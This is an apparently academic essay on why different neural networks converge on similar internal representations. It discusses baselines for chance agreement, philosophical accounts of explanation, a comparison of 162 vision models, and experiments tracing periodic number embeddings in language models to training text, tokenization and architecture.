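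The second premise needs a figure for how often networks would share a feature without a shared constraint, and the conclusion depends heavily on that figure. If the chance rate in the invented example were 0.6 instead of 0.2, five matches would give a likelihood ratio of only 7.6, while a rate of 0.05 would give a ratio of about 1.9 million.

Even for written answers, the right baseline is hard to find. Jiang and colleagues used answers to different requests, which Schaeffer and colleagues found to have a median similarity of about 0.11. But answers to the same request will be more similar than that because they are about the same thing. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 when a language model sorted the answers by idea and 0.72 when a clustering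 method did. Jiang and colleagues' range for pairs of models starts at 0.71, which is about what we would expect from answers with different ideas.

Schaeffer and colleagues still find an effect under the stricter comparison. Between 20% and 32% of their pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of pairs in one of the original experiments. But that experiment compared answers from the same model, so it provides little evidence about agreement between models. They conclude that the published evidence doesn't establish a hivemind and leave open whether one exists.

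Neither study has a human baseline. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and a group of human writers might do so as often as the models. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid online volunteers but discarded it because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers. Shared ancestry can therefore affect the comparison group as well as the models.

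The difficulty is more basic for internal representations. We can list the sequences a die might have produced, but nobody has a list of the ways a network might have represented French text, let alone a probability for each. Shuffling the inputs shows what similarity score to expect by chance, but not how likely a network would be to acquire a given feature if nothing favored it. The clock networks are a rare exception, since two networks that each picked one of the 56 possible frequencies at random would agree 1 time in 56. But even for these networks, we have no comparable list of the algorithms they could have learned.

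Researchers can replace the missing figure with a measured one if they say what it is a baseline for. Untrained networks give the rate before any learning, while training networks on random labels gives the rate without useful labels. An energy profile that appears even with random labels, as in Chowers and Weiss's networks, is no evidence that useful labels matter, but it may be strong evidence for another constraint, such as the statistics of photographs.

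### Convergence as the default

So far we have treated a match as the surprising outcome. In the post *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, Mineault (2026) argues that if the Platonic representation hypothesis is right, we should expect capable networks and brains to converge, and should study their differences instead. Those differences might reveal what is peculiar to the brain, such as its wiring or the limits under which it works.

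He notes that artificial networks account for only about half of the variance in the responses of neurons in high-level visual cortex, a figure that has barely changed in ten years. He also cites a 2025 study by Linsley, Feng and Serre, in which networks that classify images with more than about 70% accuracy account for these responses less well than less accurate networks do. Other work found that it is harder to predict the activity of artificial networks from brain activity than to predict brain activity from the networks, which suggests that the networks represent things the brain does not.

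The reversal is consistent with Baras's point that what calls for an explanation depends on what we already know. Someone who is nearly certain that a constraint exists would expect another matching network and be surprised by one without the feature. But expecting a regularity doesn't explain it. In Baras's example, a coin has landed heads a thousand times in a row. Nobody would be surprised by another head, but the run would still need an explanation.

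Too many differences would also cast doubt on convergence as the default expectation. Mineault concludes from his evidence that vision models and brains are not converging. One could treat each difference as a peculiarity of the brain, or take them together as evidence that convergence was the wrong expectation. The second reading seems at least as natural when the differences persist as networks improve, since the convergence hypothesis predicts that they should shrink.

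### From some constraint to a particular one

If the networks are independent enough and sufficiently unlikely to converge by chance, they probably share some constraint, but we may not know what it is. Similarly, we can be confident that some mechanism makes the coin alternate without knowing whether it is a magnet or a trick of the hand.

Finding the same feature in more networks won't identify the constraint behind it. Suppose one researcher thinks networks share a feature because they learned from similar text, and another thinks they share it because the task leaves no good alternative. If both explanations give the feature a probability of 0.9 in every network, the likelihood ratio between them is 1 whether the researchers examine five networks or five hundred. The researchers need a case in which their explanations predict different results, such as networks that perform the same task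 after learning from very different text.

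## What would explain a convergence, and what evidence would show it

A language model with an induction circuit can continue a repeated name by looking up what followed it earlier in the text. Researchers who find this circuit in many language models can ask four questions about it:

1. How does a particular network use the circuit?
2. Why did that network acquire it?
3. Why do all networks of some class, such as Transformers trained on web text, have it?
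4. Why do the exceptions lack it?

Even a complete description of the circuit explains only how a network uses it, not why the network has it. Suppose one network learns the circuit from text, and a programmer writes the same weights into a second network by hand. Any description of the first finished network is also true of the second. But the two networks have the circuit for different reasons, so the description can't contain those reasons.

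Describing the induction circuit in a hundred networks shows how each network uses it and that it is common, but not why it is common. A description can sometimes explain why a network lacks the circuit. For example, a Transformer with a single layer can't contain it, because the circuit's two attention heads have to be in different layers. But this doesn't explain why a network with enough layers might not form the circuit.

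The same limit follows from how *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines faithfulness. An explanation of a network's internal workings is faithful to the extent that the intermediate steps it describes match the network's activations at each layer, so it could be perfectly faithful without mentioning training. Barez and colleagues point out that people specify how models learn but not what they learn, and their survey treats circuits and the formation of mechanisms during training as separate subjects.

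We can also know why networks share a feature without knowing what they use it for. Chowers and Weiss found much of what causes the energy profile in the first layer of image networks, but deep networks classify images about as well when that layer stays random.

### Interventions, mechanisms and irrelevant details

Philosophers disagree about what an explanation has to provide. According to James Woodward's 2003 book *Making Things Happen*, an explanation has to show how the outcome would change if we intervened on its cause. An intervention changes the proposed cause without affecting the outcome by any other route. A falling barometer often comes before a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one, so the barometer reading doesn't explain the storm. On this view, shared training text explains a shared feature if changing the text, with everything else fixed, would change the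 feature or the number of networks that have it.

Other philosophers hold that to explain something is to describe the mechanism that produces it, meaning its parts, what they do and how they fit together. For a neural network, we have to specify whether we mean the circuit that produces its answers or the training that produces the circuit. A step-by-step history of training would explain why one network has the circuit. But the histories of a hundred networks would differ in nearly every step, because the networks began with different weights and were trained on different examples. Someone who had read all hundred might still wonder why the networks formed the same circuit.

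Batterman and Rice (2014) argue in *Minimal Model Explanations* that we can explain a pattern shared by very different systems by showing that the differences between the systems are irrelevant to it.

Their main example is the flow of fluids. Physicists can reproduce many features of real flow with a crude model in which particles hop along the lines of a hexagonal grid. In a pipe, the model gives the correct parabolic profile, with the fastest flow in the middle. No real fluid is built like this, so the model doesn't work by describing the fluid accurately. To explain why it works, physicists use a procedure called renormalisation. They replace each small block of the system with its average, then repeat the process on the result many times. Systems that begin with different details can end in the same final state, called a fixed point. Systems that share a fixed point form a universality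 class, which *Modeling Multiscale Patterns* defines as a set of systems that behave similarly despite perhaps drastic physical differences. The details that the averaging removes make no difference to the large-scale flow. The fluids and the grid model still share local influences, the conservation of certain quantities, and certain symmetries.

Probability theory has a simpler example. Add up many independent random quantities, such as dice rolls or waiting times, and the total nearly always follows a bell curve, whatever the quantities looked like individually. One detail that could distinguish them is skewness, a measure of how lopsided a distribution is. If we add two independent copies of a quantity with skewness γ, the sum has skewness

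γ/√2.

After ten doublings, the total contains 1,024 copies and its skewness is γ/32. The original lopsidedness doesn't matter because it has almost disappeared. We can also use the mathematics to find exceptions, such as distributions with extreme values so frequent that their variance is infinite. Sums of these don't approach a bell curve.

An explanation of this form would be very useful for neural networks, and Chowers and Weiss's formula for the energy profile comes close to one. The formula describes a greatly simplified image network, and it doesn't depend on the labels unless they correlate with individual patterns in the images. The derivation therefore gives a reason why networks trained on different labels should have the same profile. Finding the profile in a hundred networks trained on different labels would show that the labels didn't matter in those networks, but would give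 no reason to think they wouldn't matter in the next one.

### Lange's objections

The philosopher Marc Lange raised three objections to Batterman and Rice in 2015. First, he argued that because the grid model and a real fluid belong to the same universality class, if shared membership lets the model explain the fluid, it should also let the fluid explain the model, which no scientist would accept. Second, he argued that ending at the same fixed point is itself a feature the systems share, although Batterman and Rice deny that common features do the explaining. Third, he denied that an explanation has to account for everything it mentions. For example, someone can explain a fluid's behaviour by a symmetry without explaining why the fluid has that symmetry.

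*Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* replies that Batterman and Rice want to explain why so many different systems behave alike, not why any particular fluid behaves as it does. For that purpose, neither the grid model nor the fluid explains the other. We also can't rely on a caricature to explain real fluids until we know why its inaccuracies don't matter. The paper concedes that the fixed point may count as a common feature, but argues that we can't determine from it how accurate a model has to be.

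The reply is convincing about the asymmetry, where it draws the same distinction as the one between asking why a single network has a feature and asking why all of them do. It is less convincing about common features. An explanation of convergence has to say both what the networks share and why their differences don't matter, and it is unclear what we would gain by treating only the second part as explanatory. Lange's third objection also seems right for many purposes. If similar training text produces a shared feature, the text explains why the networks share it, even if we don't know why companies collect similar text.

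Some philosophers regard explanations by irrelevance as a separate, non-causal kind. *Universality caused* (2019) argues that the reasons for treating renormalisation explanations as non-causal are unsound. The dispute makes little practical difference for neural networks, because experiments can test claims of irrelevance as directly as claims about causes. Calling a design element irrelevant to a feature means that the feature would remain if someone changed that element.

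### Explanations that are only possible

A how-possibly explanation describes what could have produced a fact, without evidence that it did. One example is the idea that image networks respond most to medium detail because this helps them recognise objects. This is plausible, but the experiment with random labels gave evidence against it. Theorems can also be how-possibly explanations. A proof that simplified networks must converge shows what could make real networks converge, but we still need evidence that real networks meet its assumptions closely enough.

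These explanations are useful because they help researchers decide what to test. The three philosophical accounts and the questions about networks and their exceptions suggest five tests of whether the evidence supports a possible explanation.

### Five tests

If a factor causes convergence, changing it should change the convergence. If researchers change it identically for every network, the networks should still agree with each other but share something different. If they give each network a different version, the networks should agree less. Chowers and Weiss made the first kind of change when they regrouped images into new classes, and got the expected result. The experiments on number representations in the next section vary the training data. Passing this test is evidence that the factor is a cause under the conditions of the experiment. Failing it is harder to interpret, because a feature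 can have more than one sufficient cause. If similar text and a similar task would each produce the feature alone, removing only one of them would make no difference.

The account should also predict where the convergence will fail. Take Chowers and Weiss's formula with a step size of 0.1 and three patterns of strength 1, 0.3 and 0.03, which stand for broad shading, medium detail and fine detail:

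| Training steps | Broad shading | Medium detail | Fine detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| 100,000 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 33 |

After 100 steps, the response peaks at medium detail, as it does in real networks, but after 100,000 steps it is strongest for fine detail. The formula also gives equal responses if all the patterns are equally strong in the images. Where the simplified formula is a good guide, networks trained for an extremely long time, or on images processed to equalise the patterns, should therefore be exceptions. An account that passes this test explains why the exceptions lack the feature. The test could also have shown the account to be wrong, which no result could do to an account compatible with every result.

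A harder test is to derive the form of the shared structure. If two networks both learned from photographs, we have reason to expect some similarity between them, but not edge detectors or any other particular feature. Chowers and Weiss's formula passes in part, because it gives the relative response to every pattern but not the shape of the filters. An account that passes explains why the networks share this structure instead of another, and the agreement is less likely to be luck.

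A rival explanation may pass all these tests too, so the proposed explanation should also predict the correct result where the two disagree. Training on random labels provided such a test for the energy profile, and the result favoured an explanation based on image statistics and gradient descent over one based on usefulness for recognising objects.

Finally, the explanation should hold in an architecture that researchers did not use to develop it, because they can tailor an explanation to the peculiarities of the networks they study without noticing. Chowers and Weiss's formula is a partial success because it fits networks more complex than the one it was derived for, but all of them are convolutional. An image Transformer would be a harder test. Success in a new architecture makes it less likely that the explanation depends on features specific to the old one, and we need that assurance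 before applying it to models that nobody has examined.

Interventions and comparisons with rival explanations are the most important tests, because an explanation can correctly predict the form of the representations in several architectures and still describe only a side effect of the real cause.

### A comparison of 162 vision models

Training large models repeatedly is expensive, so researchers often compare models that already exist. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, did this with 162 vision models to find out which parts of their representations recur and why. Their procedure was as follows:

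1. Pass 22,248 photographs of everyday objects, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds, through every model, and record the vectors in the last layer before the output.
2. Turn the distance d between each pair of vectors into a similarity, exp(−d²/2σ²), where σ sets the scale for that model.
3. Approximate each model's table of similarities with 50 dimensions. A dimension gives every photograph a weight of zero or more. One might give high weights to animals, for example, and another to red things.
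4. For every pair of models, match the dimensions one to one and score how closely each pair of matched dimensions agrees.
5. Average a dimension's scores over the other 161 models, corrected for the agreement that remains after shuffling the photographs.

A score of 1 would mean that every other model has the same dimension, and a score of 0 would mean that agreement is at chance. The 8,100 dimensions scored between almost 0 and 0.54. When the researchers repeated the procedure on a single model, the median agreement was 0.84, so the most universal dimensions reached about 64% of the agreement the method could have found. Untrained networks scored near zero, so the photographs and the architecture alone don't produce these dimensions.

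Mahner and colleagues then asked people to label 1,059 of the dimensions from the 64 photographs with the highest weights on each. People found no clear pattern in 78% of the least universal dimensions, but in only 4% of the most universal. For 80% of the most universal dimensions, the photographs shared a kind of object or a concept, sometimes together with a similar appearance. An explanation of convergence therefore needs to account for why models share dimensions that mostly correspond to kinds of objects or concepts. In the abstract, they also suggest that interpretability and meaning are implicit factors driving universality. But people judged the dimensions after training had finished, so their ability to interpret a dimension can't have caused the models to learn it.

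To look for causes, the researchers scored each model by averaging the scores of its 50 dimensions, then compared models that differed mainly in one respect. The percentages in the table are estimates of how much of the variation between models each factor accounts for.

| Factor | Models compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 64 image classifiers trained on the same pictures | 7%, not significant |
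| Task | 23 networks with the same architecture and training pictures | 60%, significant |
| Method of learning without labels | 10 networks with the same architecture and training pictures | a large difference (1.76 standard deviations), not significant |
| Learning from captions, pictures or both | 9 Transformers with the same training pictures | 38%, not significant |
| Amount of data | 12 models trained on a smaller or a larger version of ImageNet | almost no difference |
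| Choice of web dataset | 7 CLIP models of the same design | less variation than in random groups of seven models |
| Number of adjustable values | all 162 models | correlation of 0.08 |
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 101 models | correlation of −0.04 |

Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single one of these factors accounts for universality. The results support this for the collection as a whole, but they don't show that none of the factors has an effect. Among the 23 networks that differed only in their task, those that classified objects or scenes had clearly more universal dimensions than those that learned tasks such as removing noise. The researchers report this effect and treat it as a modest influence within a group that scored low overall.

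Several of the other comparisons are too small to rule out a substantial effect. The 95% confidence interval for architecture reaches 29% of the variation, and the comparison included only six MLP-Mixers, which use neither attention nor convolution, and three hybrids. For the methods of learning without labels, the p-value was 0.065 after correction for multiple tests. The other figures imply that the correction multiplied each p-value by five, so the original would be near 0.013. The difference of 1.76 standard deviations between ten networks may be due to chance, but it does not show that the method makes no difference.

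### What such a comparison can rule out

Comparing existing models can show that a factor isn't necessary. If networks without attention share a dimension with Transformers, that dimension can't require attention. An average score doesn't quite establish that they share it, because 99 of the 162 models are convolutional. A dimension identical in all 99 and absent from the rest would score 98/161, or 0.61, which is higher than any score in the study. A dimension found only in the 51 Transformers could score at most 0.31. But if most universal dimensions belonged to one architecture, the convolutional networks should have scored well above the Transformers, and the study found no reliable difference.

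The comparison can also rule out a strong relationship with a factor that varies widely. With 162 models and a correlation of 0.08 between size and universality, the 95% interval runs from about −0.08 to 0.23, provided the models are independent. A linear effect of size could then account for at most about 5% of the variation in universality.

If the models hardly differ in some factor, comparing them reveals little about that factor, however important it is. Fires need oxygen, but nobody would discover this by comparing houses that burned down with houses that didn't, because all of them had oxygen. A small calculation gives the size of the problem. Suppose that universality depends on a factor with strength b, that the factor has a standard deviation of s among the models, and that everything else contributes random variation with a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between the factor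 and universality is then

r = bs / √(b²s² + 1).

With b = 2 and s = 1, the correlation is 0.89. If the models vary a tenth as much in the factor, the correlation falls to 0.20, even though the factor's causal effect is the same.

Training data is the clearest case in the study. The larger and smaller versions of ImageNet come from one project and contain the same sort of photographs, and the seven CLIP models all learned from very large collections of captioned pictures. The CLIP models were compared with random groups of seven models, which also differed in architecture, task and size. The lower variation among the CLIP models therefore shows only that the choice of dataset matters less than all these differences combined, and it could still matter a good deal.

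In a separate analysis, Mahner and colleagues compared four networks that differed only in their training data. The network trained solely on faces scored 0.056, while those trained on varied pictures of objects scored 0.102 to 0.106. A single faces-only network is weak evidence, but it suggests that the training pictures matter once they differ enough. The researchers acknowledge that their collection favours models suited to tasks that people find useful.

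The study's one intervention was further training on human judgments of similarity, and universality rose after it in eight of the nine models examined. If rises and falls were equally likely and the models independent, eight or more rises would happen by chance about 2% of the time. So training models to agree with people probably gives them more of the common dimensions. But the other models had acquired these dimensions without such training, so it can't explain why they were alike in the first place.

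Models with more universal dimensions were also better at predicting activity in the visual cortex of macaques (a correlation of 0.74) and people's judgments about which of three objects is the odd one out (0.76). Mahner and colleagues suggest that models, monkeys and people all reflect the same visual world. For now this is a how-possibly explanation. Networks might also agree with people because people chose what to photograph and which tasks the networks should learn. The study contains no case in which these two explanations predict different results.

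### Expecting a feature in an unexamined model

An explanation gives us grounds for expecting a feature in a model that nobody has examined. Suppose 162 models all have some feature and nobody knows why. If they were a random sample of the models people might build, we could be 95% confident that fewer than 2% of such models lack it, because if 1.8% lacked it, the chance of finding no exception among 162 would be only 0.982¹⁶², or about 5%. But the 2% figure doesn't apply to the next important model, because that model isn't a random draw from the old ones and may have a new architecture or a new kind of training data.

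If we know why the 162 models share the feature, we can check whether the new model meets the same conditions. To predict the energy profile of a new image network with Chowers and Weiss's formula, a researcher would measure how strong each pattern is in the training images, find out roughly how long training lasted, and check that the labels don't depend on single patterns. Training the network on pictures of sound waves instead of photographs would change the pattern strengths and therefore the prediction. Without the explanation, we would have to guess whether the switch matters.

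The prediction is only as reliable as the evidence behind it. An explanation that holds in convolutional networks gives some reason to expect the feature in an image Transformer, and a stronger reason if the derivation doesn't depend on anything unique to convolutional networks. The new model might also contain something that overrides the usual cause, which no study of the old models could have revealed.

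These expectations matter in practice because researchers want to apply what they learn about one model to others. For example, someone might build a monitor that reads a particular feature to detect when a model is about to behave badly. Barez and colleagues list transferring such methods beyond Transformers among the field's open problems. If the monitor's designer knew why Transformers share the feature, they could judge whether to look for it in a different kind of model. They would still need an intervention to find out whether the new model uses the feature in the same way.

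## Explaining convergence by shared training data: the case of numbers

Number representations in language models suit these tests because researchers can train small models repeatedly while changing only the text, the architecture or the optimizer (the rule that turns the loss into weight changes). In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a pattern with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in how models represent the numbers from 0 to 999. It appears in Transformers such as GPT-2, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, in Mamba and other models without standard attention, and in GloVe and FastText, two older methods that learn a vector for each word from the words around it. Fu and colleagues trace the pattern to the training text. Their evidence is strong for the pattern but weaker for the more useful structure that only some of these models have.

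### The spectrum of an embedding

A language model begins by looking up a fixed vector, called an embedding, for each token. Llama 3's tokenizer gives every whole number from 0 to 999 its own token, so a model that uses it has 1,000 number embeddings. Fu and colleagues look for repeating patterns in them with a Fourier transform, which works as follows:

1. Put the embeddings in numerical order and take one coordinate of each. This gives a sequence of 1,000 values.
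2. Choose a period, such as 10, and multiply the sequence by a wave that repeats every ten numbers. Add up the products. If the values rise and fall in step with the wave, the total is large, and otherwise the products mostly cancel.
3. Do this with both a cosine and a sine wave, so that it doesn't matter where the rise begins. Square the two totals and add them.
4. Add up the results for all coordinates. This is the power at period 10.
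5. Repeat for the other periods.

In symbols, the power at frequency ν, which is 1 divided by the period, is

‖(1/√N) Σₙ e(n) exp(−2πiνn)‖²,

where e(n) is the embedding of the number n, N is 1,000, and the exponential combines the cosine and the sine. A plot of the power at every frequency is the spectrum. A peak at period 10 means that some part of the embedding tends to repeat every ten numbers.

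### The same peaks without a model

Fu and colleagues also calculated the spectrum of how often each number occurs in the training text. This spectrum had peaks at the same periods, even though no network was involved.

Round numbers occur more often than their neighbours because people prefer them. In *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English*, Woodin, Winter and colleagues (2023) counted 1.7 million numbers in a collection of British texts and conversations. The number 100 occurred 14,819 times, compared with 881 for 99 and 429 for 101. After allowing for size and other kinds of roundness, they found that being a multiple of ten made a number about twelve times as frequent, while being a multiple of five made almost no difference. In *On Round Numbers*, Jansen and Pollmann (2001) had already found that roundness affects frequency in Dutch, English, German and French.

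A preference for multiples of ten can account for all three peaks. A list of values that spikes at every tenth number repeats with period 10, but a single smooth wave can't produce such sharp spikes, so the list requires a sum of waves with periods 10, 5, 3⅓, 2½ and 2. The peaks at periods 2 and 5 would therefore appear even if people had no separate preference for even numbers or multiples of five.

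This shows that the text contains the pattern, but not that networks learn it from the text. To test that, Fu and colleagues trained a Transformer on text in which they had replaced every number with a random one, drawn so that each number kept its overall frequency. The peaks remained. Only frequency distinguishes 100 from 101 in this text, so the peaks in this model must come from the frequencies. This probably happens because a language model has to give common tokens a higher probability, and these models use the same vectors to read tokens and to predict them. The vector for a common number would then have to differ from the vector for a rare one.

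### Why a peak doesn't reveal the remainder

Fu and colleagues prove that a peak at period 10, though suggestive, doesn't imply that a model groups numbers by their last digit (their remainder after division by 10).

Suppose that each embedding is a single position on a line, and that we want to separate even from odd numbers. Place the number n at

A × (remainder of n after division by 2) + B × (n/2, rounded down).

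With A = 1 and B = 0.1, the even numbers 0, 2, 4 and 6 lie at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the odd numbers 1, 3, 5 and 7 lie at 1, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. A threshold at 0.5 separates them. With B = 10, the numbers from 0 to 7 lie at 0, 1, 10, 11, 20, 21, 30 and 31, so even and odd numbers alternate along the line. The best threshold classifies only five of the eight correctly, and with 1,000 numbers it would do barely better than guessing.

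The power at period 2 is the same in both arrangements. It depends only on the difference between the average positions of the even and odd numbers, which is 1 in both, and not on how widely the numbers in each group are spread.

Fu and colleagues also prove that a linear probe can't recover the remainder if there is no power at the period or its harmonics. This holds only for probes that rely on differences between group averages. For example, if the numbers 0 to 5 lie at −1, 1, −1, 1, 2 and −2, the even and odd numbers both average zero, so the power at period 2 is zero, yet a threshold at zero classifies four of the six correctly as even or odd. The exception doesn't affect their experiments, because their probe is a logistic regression, which gives the positions no weight when the group averages are equal.

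So power at a period is necessary for such a probe to work, but not sufficient. Fu and colleagues therefore distinguish spectral convergence, in which models share the peaks, from geometric convergence, in which a linear probe can also recover the remainder from the embedding.

### Changing the training text

To find out what produces readable remainders, Fu and colleagues trained models with about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of educational web text. They scored each model with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for a perfect probe:

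κ = 100 × (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T),

where T is the period. A score of 85.4 at period 10 means that the probe found the last digit of about 87% of the numbers.

They then kept the Transformer and the optimizer fixed and removed different kinds of information from the training:

| Change | What the model could still learn from | Score at period 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Up to 1,024 tokens at a time | 85.4 |
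| At most eight numbers visible together | Text, with fewer other numbers | 77.2 |
| Context of 64 tokens | Nearby text and numbers | 72.0 |
| At most two numbers visible together | Text, with at most one other number | 53.0 |
| Context of 8 tokens | A short phrase | 51.7 |
| One number visible at a time | The text around each number | 45.0 |
| Context of 2 tokens | One neighbouring token | 40.6 |
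| Sequences of numbers swapped between documents | The order of numbers, in unrelated text | 28.8 |
| Every number redrawn at random | Overall frequency only | About 0 |

All these models had nearly the same peaks. The frequencies of numbers therefore explain the peaks, but they don't explain the readable remainders, which also require a model to learn where each number occurs.

Moving the numbers to unrelated documents lowered the score from 85.4 to 28.8, which shows that the surrounding text matters a great deal. At 28.8, the probe still finds the last digit of 36% of the numbers, compared with 10% by guessing, so the order of the numbers also carries some of the information. The text carries some of the information even without other numbers, since models that saw one number at a time scored 45.0.

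Each source's contribution is harder to determine because the changes overlap. Fu and colleagues showed a model one number at a time by blocking its access to text past the midpoint between that number and the next. This hid the other numbers but also shortened the available text, so some of the fall from 85.4 to 45.0 may be due to the lost text. Fu and colleagues also don't identify which words or phrases carry information about last digits.

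### Changing the architecture and the optimizer

In their main comparison of architectures, a Transformer scored 85 at period 10 and an LSTM (a recurrent network) scored at chance. But the Transformer used a newer optimizer, called Muon, while the LSTM used the more common AdamW. The fairer comparison is with the AdamW Transformer:

| Architecture | Score at period 10 with Muon | Score at period 10 with AdamW |
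|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM | – | About 0 |

The LSTM was also smaller, with 232 million parameters to the Transformer's 320 million. This probably doesn't account for a gap of 72 points, since an LSTM with 4 layers did as well as one with 12. Recurrence alone doesn't explain the gap either, because Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 also carry a running state from token to token. Neither optimizer was better for every architecture.

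The LSTM had even more power at period 10 than the Transformer. But Fu and colleagues also measured the ratio of the distance between the groups to the spread within them, along the direction that best separates the groups. This ratio was about a hundred times smaller in the LSTM. The LSTM's groups had different averages but overlapped, as in the example with alternating even and odd numbers.

This ratio describes the finished embeddings but doesn't explain why training an LSTM produces them. An experiment with residual connections gives a better clue. These connections, which are part of the Transformer's design, add a layer's input to its output so that information can bypass the layer. With them, the 12-layer LSTM scored 85 at period 2 and 39 at period 10. Most of the effect at period 2 therefore depends on something that an LSTM can have too. We don't know why residual connections help,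 or why the LSTM still does much worse than the Transformer at period 10.

### Learning from addition alone

Fu and colleagues found that models can also learn readable remainders without any ordinary text. They trained Transformers from random weights only on addition problems. When the problems had up to nine digits, so that most numbers took several tokens, the models reached nearly perfect scores at periods 2, 5 and 10 with both optimizers. When every number was a single token, the scores stayed near chance, and the peaks varied with the optimizer and the random seed.

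Their explanation is that the tokenizer changes the task. In 456,789 + 111,322 = 568,111, the last tokens of the two numbers are 789 and 322. They add up to 1,111, so the model has to output 111 and carry 1. Each token of an answer satisfies

c = (a + b + carry) mod 1000,

where a and b are the matching tokens of the numbers being added. The model must therefore learn addition that wraps round at 1,000. A pattern with a period of 2, 5 or 10 is useful here because these periods divide 1,000. A model that adds single-token numbers never has to wrap round.

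The two sets of problems also differed in length and in how often the models were trained on each one, but a further experiment isolated the tokenizer's effect. On the same six-digit problems, the peaks and readable remainders appeared with a tokenizer that split numbers into groups of three digits, but not with one that kept most of the numbers whole.

The addition problems give another reason to connect the peaks with number frequencies. In the single-token problems, the number k occurs 2,001 − k times, so the frequencies fall smoothly with no period of 10. The sums also never wrapped round, and the decimal peaks didn't appear. The peaks did appear in the nine-digit problems, although multiples of ten were presumably no more common than other numbers. Number frequencies are therefore one sufficient cause of the peaks, and addition with several tokens is another.

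Fu and colleagues then changed the base of the number system. In base 10, the probes could perfectly read the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, and in base 15, those after division by 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the peaks fell at arbitrary frequencies and the probes did no better than chance. Fu and colleagues suggest that this is because addition modulo 10 splits into separate problems modulo 2 and modulo 5, and addition modulo 15 into problems modulo 3 and modulo 5. Addition modulo 16 has no such split, because 16 is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2.

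This explanation is a conjecture, and some evidence counts against it. Networks that add modulo 113 have nothing to split either, because 113 is prime, but they still learn waves. The conjecture also doesn't explain why the models didn't learn to track whether numbers are even or odd, which could give them part of the answer in base 16.

### Circles, curves and maps from co-occurrence

Fu and colleagues identified their causes by experiment, and don't derive from the text what a trained model's embeddings should look like. Such a derivation exists for months, years and places. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from how often two words occur near each other compared with chance:

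M = (P_ij − P_iP_j) / ½(P_ij + P_iP_j).

Here P_ij is the probability that words i and j occur together, and P_i and P_j are their separate probabilities. M is zero if the two words occur together as often as chance would predict. Earlier work had shown that simple word-embedding models learn the strongest patterns, or eigenvectors, in the table of these values.

How often two months occur together depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year. For example, January and February occur together about as often as November and December. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry and prove that it turns the patterns in the table into waves.

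A version with four seasons is small enough to check by hand. Suppose that M is 1 for a season with itself, 0.4 for neighbouring seasons and 0.1 for opposite ones. In the order spring, summer, autumn, winter, the first row of the table is 1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.4, and each further row is the same list shifted by one place. Multiplying this table by the pattern (1, 0, −1, 0) gives the same pattern back, multiplied by 0.9. The pattern (0, 1, 0, −1) is equally strong, while (1, −1, 1, −1) has a strength of only 0.3. If we use the two strongest patterns as coordinates, spring lies at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1). The seasons form a circle in the right order. (A fourth pattern, equal for all seasons, drops out because it doesn't distinguish them.)

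With more words, there are faster waves too. Suppose that M falls exponentially with distance, as it roughly does for months, and that a year runs from −1 to 1. The size of the nth wave is then approximately

aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)),

where σ is the distance over which M falls to about 37%. If σ is 0.5, or three months, the second wave is 56% as large as the first, and the third is 39% as large. The embedding is therefore mainly a circle, with smaller ripples. Historical years don't wrap round, so the theory gives an open curve for them. For places, it gives slow waves across the map, from which a linear probe can recover latitude and longitude.

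These predictions closely match word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of large language models. The proof covers only the word embeddings. Language models also adjust their vectors to the context, and the circle becomes clearer from layer to layer when a prompt shows that "May" is a month.

Karkada and colleagues also removed every case of two months occurring together from the Wikipedia statistics. The months still formed a circle in the right order (they left May out of this test). The order comes from the months' co-occurrence with other, seasonal words. "Ski", for example, occurs more with December and "beach" more with August. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the circle, while number words, which have no season, did not restore it. Something similar may explain why Fu and colleagues' models learned part of the last digit even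 when given one number at a time.

In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) recovered the circle of months from a smaller collection of Wikipedia text and extended the theory to other symmetries. In Bach's chorales, how often two chords occur near each other stays roughly the same if both are shifted in pitch or inverted. They used this to predict how embeddings would arrange the 24 major and minor chords, and the real embeddings matched the prediction with a cosine similarity of 0.98. They report 0.91 for a Transformer trained on chords, but this is weaker evidence because they calculated that prediction from the Transformer's own embeddings instead of the music.

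The theory of co-occurrence doesn't explain all the number results. If M depended only on the distance between two numbers and fell smoothly as that distance grew, the embeddings would contain slow waves, as they do for years, but no peak at period 10. M also compares co-occurrence with each word's own frequency, so the theory would give all numbers the same vector if they occurred in the same contexts, as they do in the text with randomly redrawn numbers. Fu and colleagues' Transformer still had peaks when trained on that text. "Shared training data" therefore covers at least two different causes: how often a number occurs and what it occurs with.

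### How the explanations do on the five tests

| Test | Peaks | Readable remainders |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the factor changes the outcome | Partly passed: frequencies alone are enough to produce peaks, but nobody removed their pattern from ordinary text | Passed for the text, the tokenizer and residual connections |
| The account predicts exceptions | Partly passed: single-token addition has no pattern in its frequencies and no decimal peaks | Mostly failed: researchers discovered the LSTM's failure instead of predicting it |
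| The form follows from the account | Passed: frequent multiples of ten give periods 10, 5 and 2 | Passed in part for addition, not for ordinary text |
| It does better than a rival | Passed against usefulness for arithmetic | Undecided |
| It holds in new architectures | Passed | Passed for Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet, but not for a plain LSTM |

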